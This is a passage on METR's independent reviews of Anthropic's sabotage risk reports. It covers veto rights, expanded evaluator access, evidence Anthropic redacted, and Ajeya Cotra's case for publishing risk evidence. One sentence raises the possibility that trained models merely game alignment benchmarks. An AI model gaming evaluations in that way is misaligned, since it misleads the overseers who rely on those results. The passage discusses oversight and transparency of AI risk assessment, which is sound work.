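Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. The company removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. The verdict's harsh wording suggests the veto did not soften it much, although outsiders can't see a review that a company has blocked.

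METR had been given more information before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For METR's review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic provided unpublished evidence and answered more than two dozen questions. Even then, Anthropic selected much of what the reviewers saw.

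### Wider access and missing evidence

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The team behind the October review had started earlier and did not have this access.

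Wider access lets an evaluator look for evidence that the developer did not choose to present, but readers may not get to see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can happen, although it deals with a different question, how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

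Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that such evidence should be public wherever possible. Cotra observes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists judge for themselves and would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to a company.

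Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited time make complete openness impossible. METR's own report on the OpenAI incident explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code.
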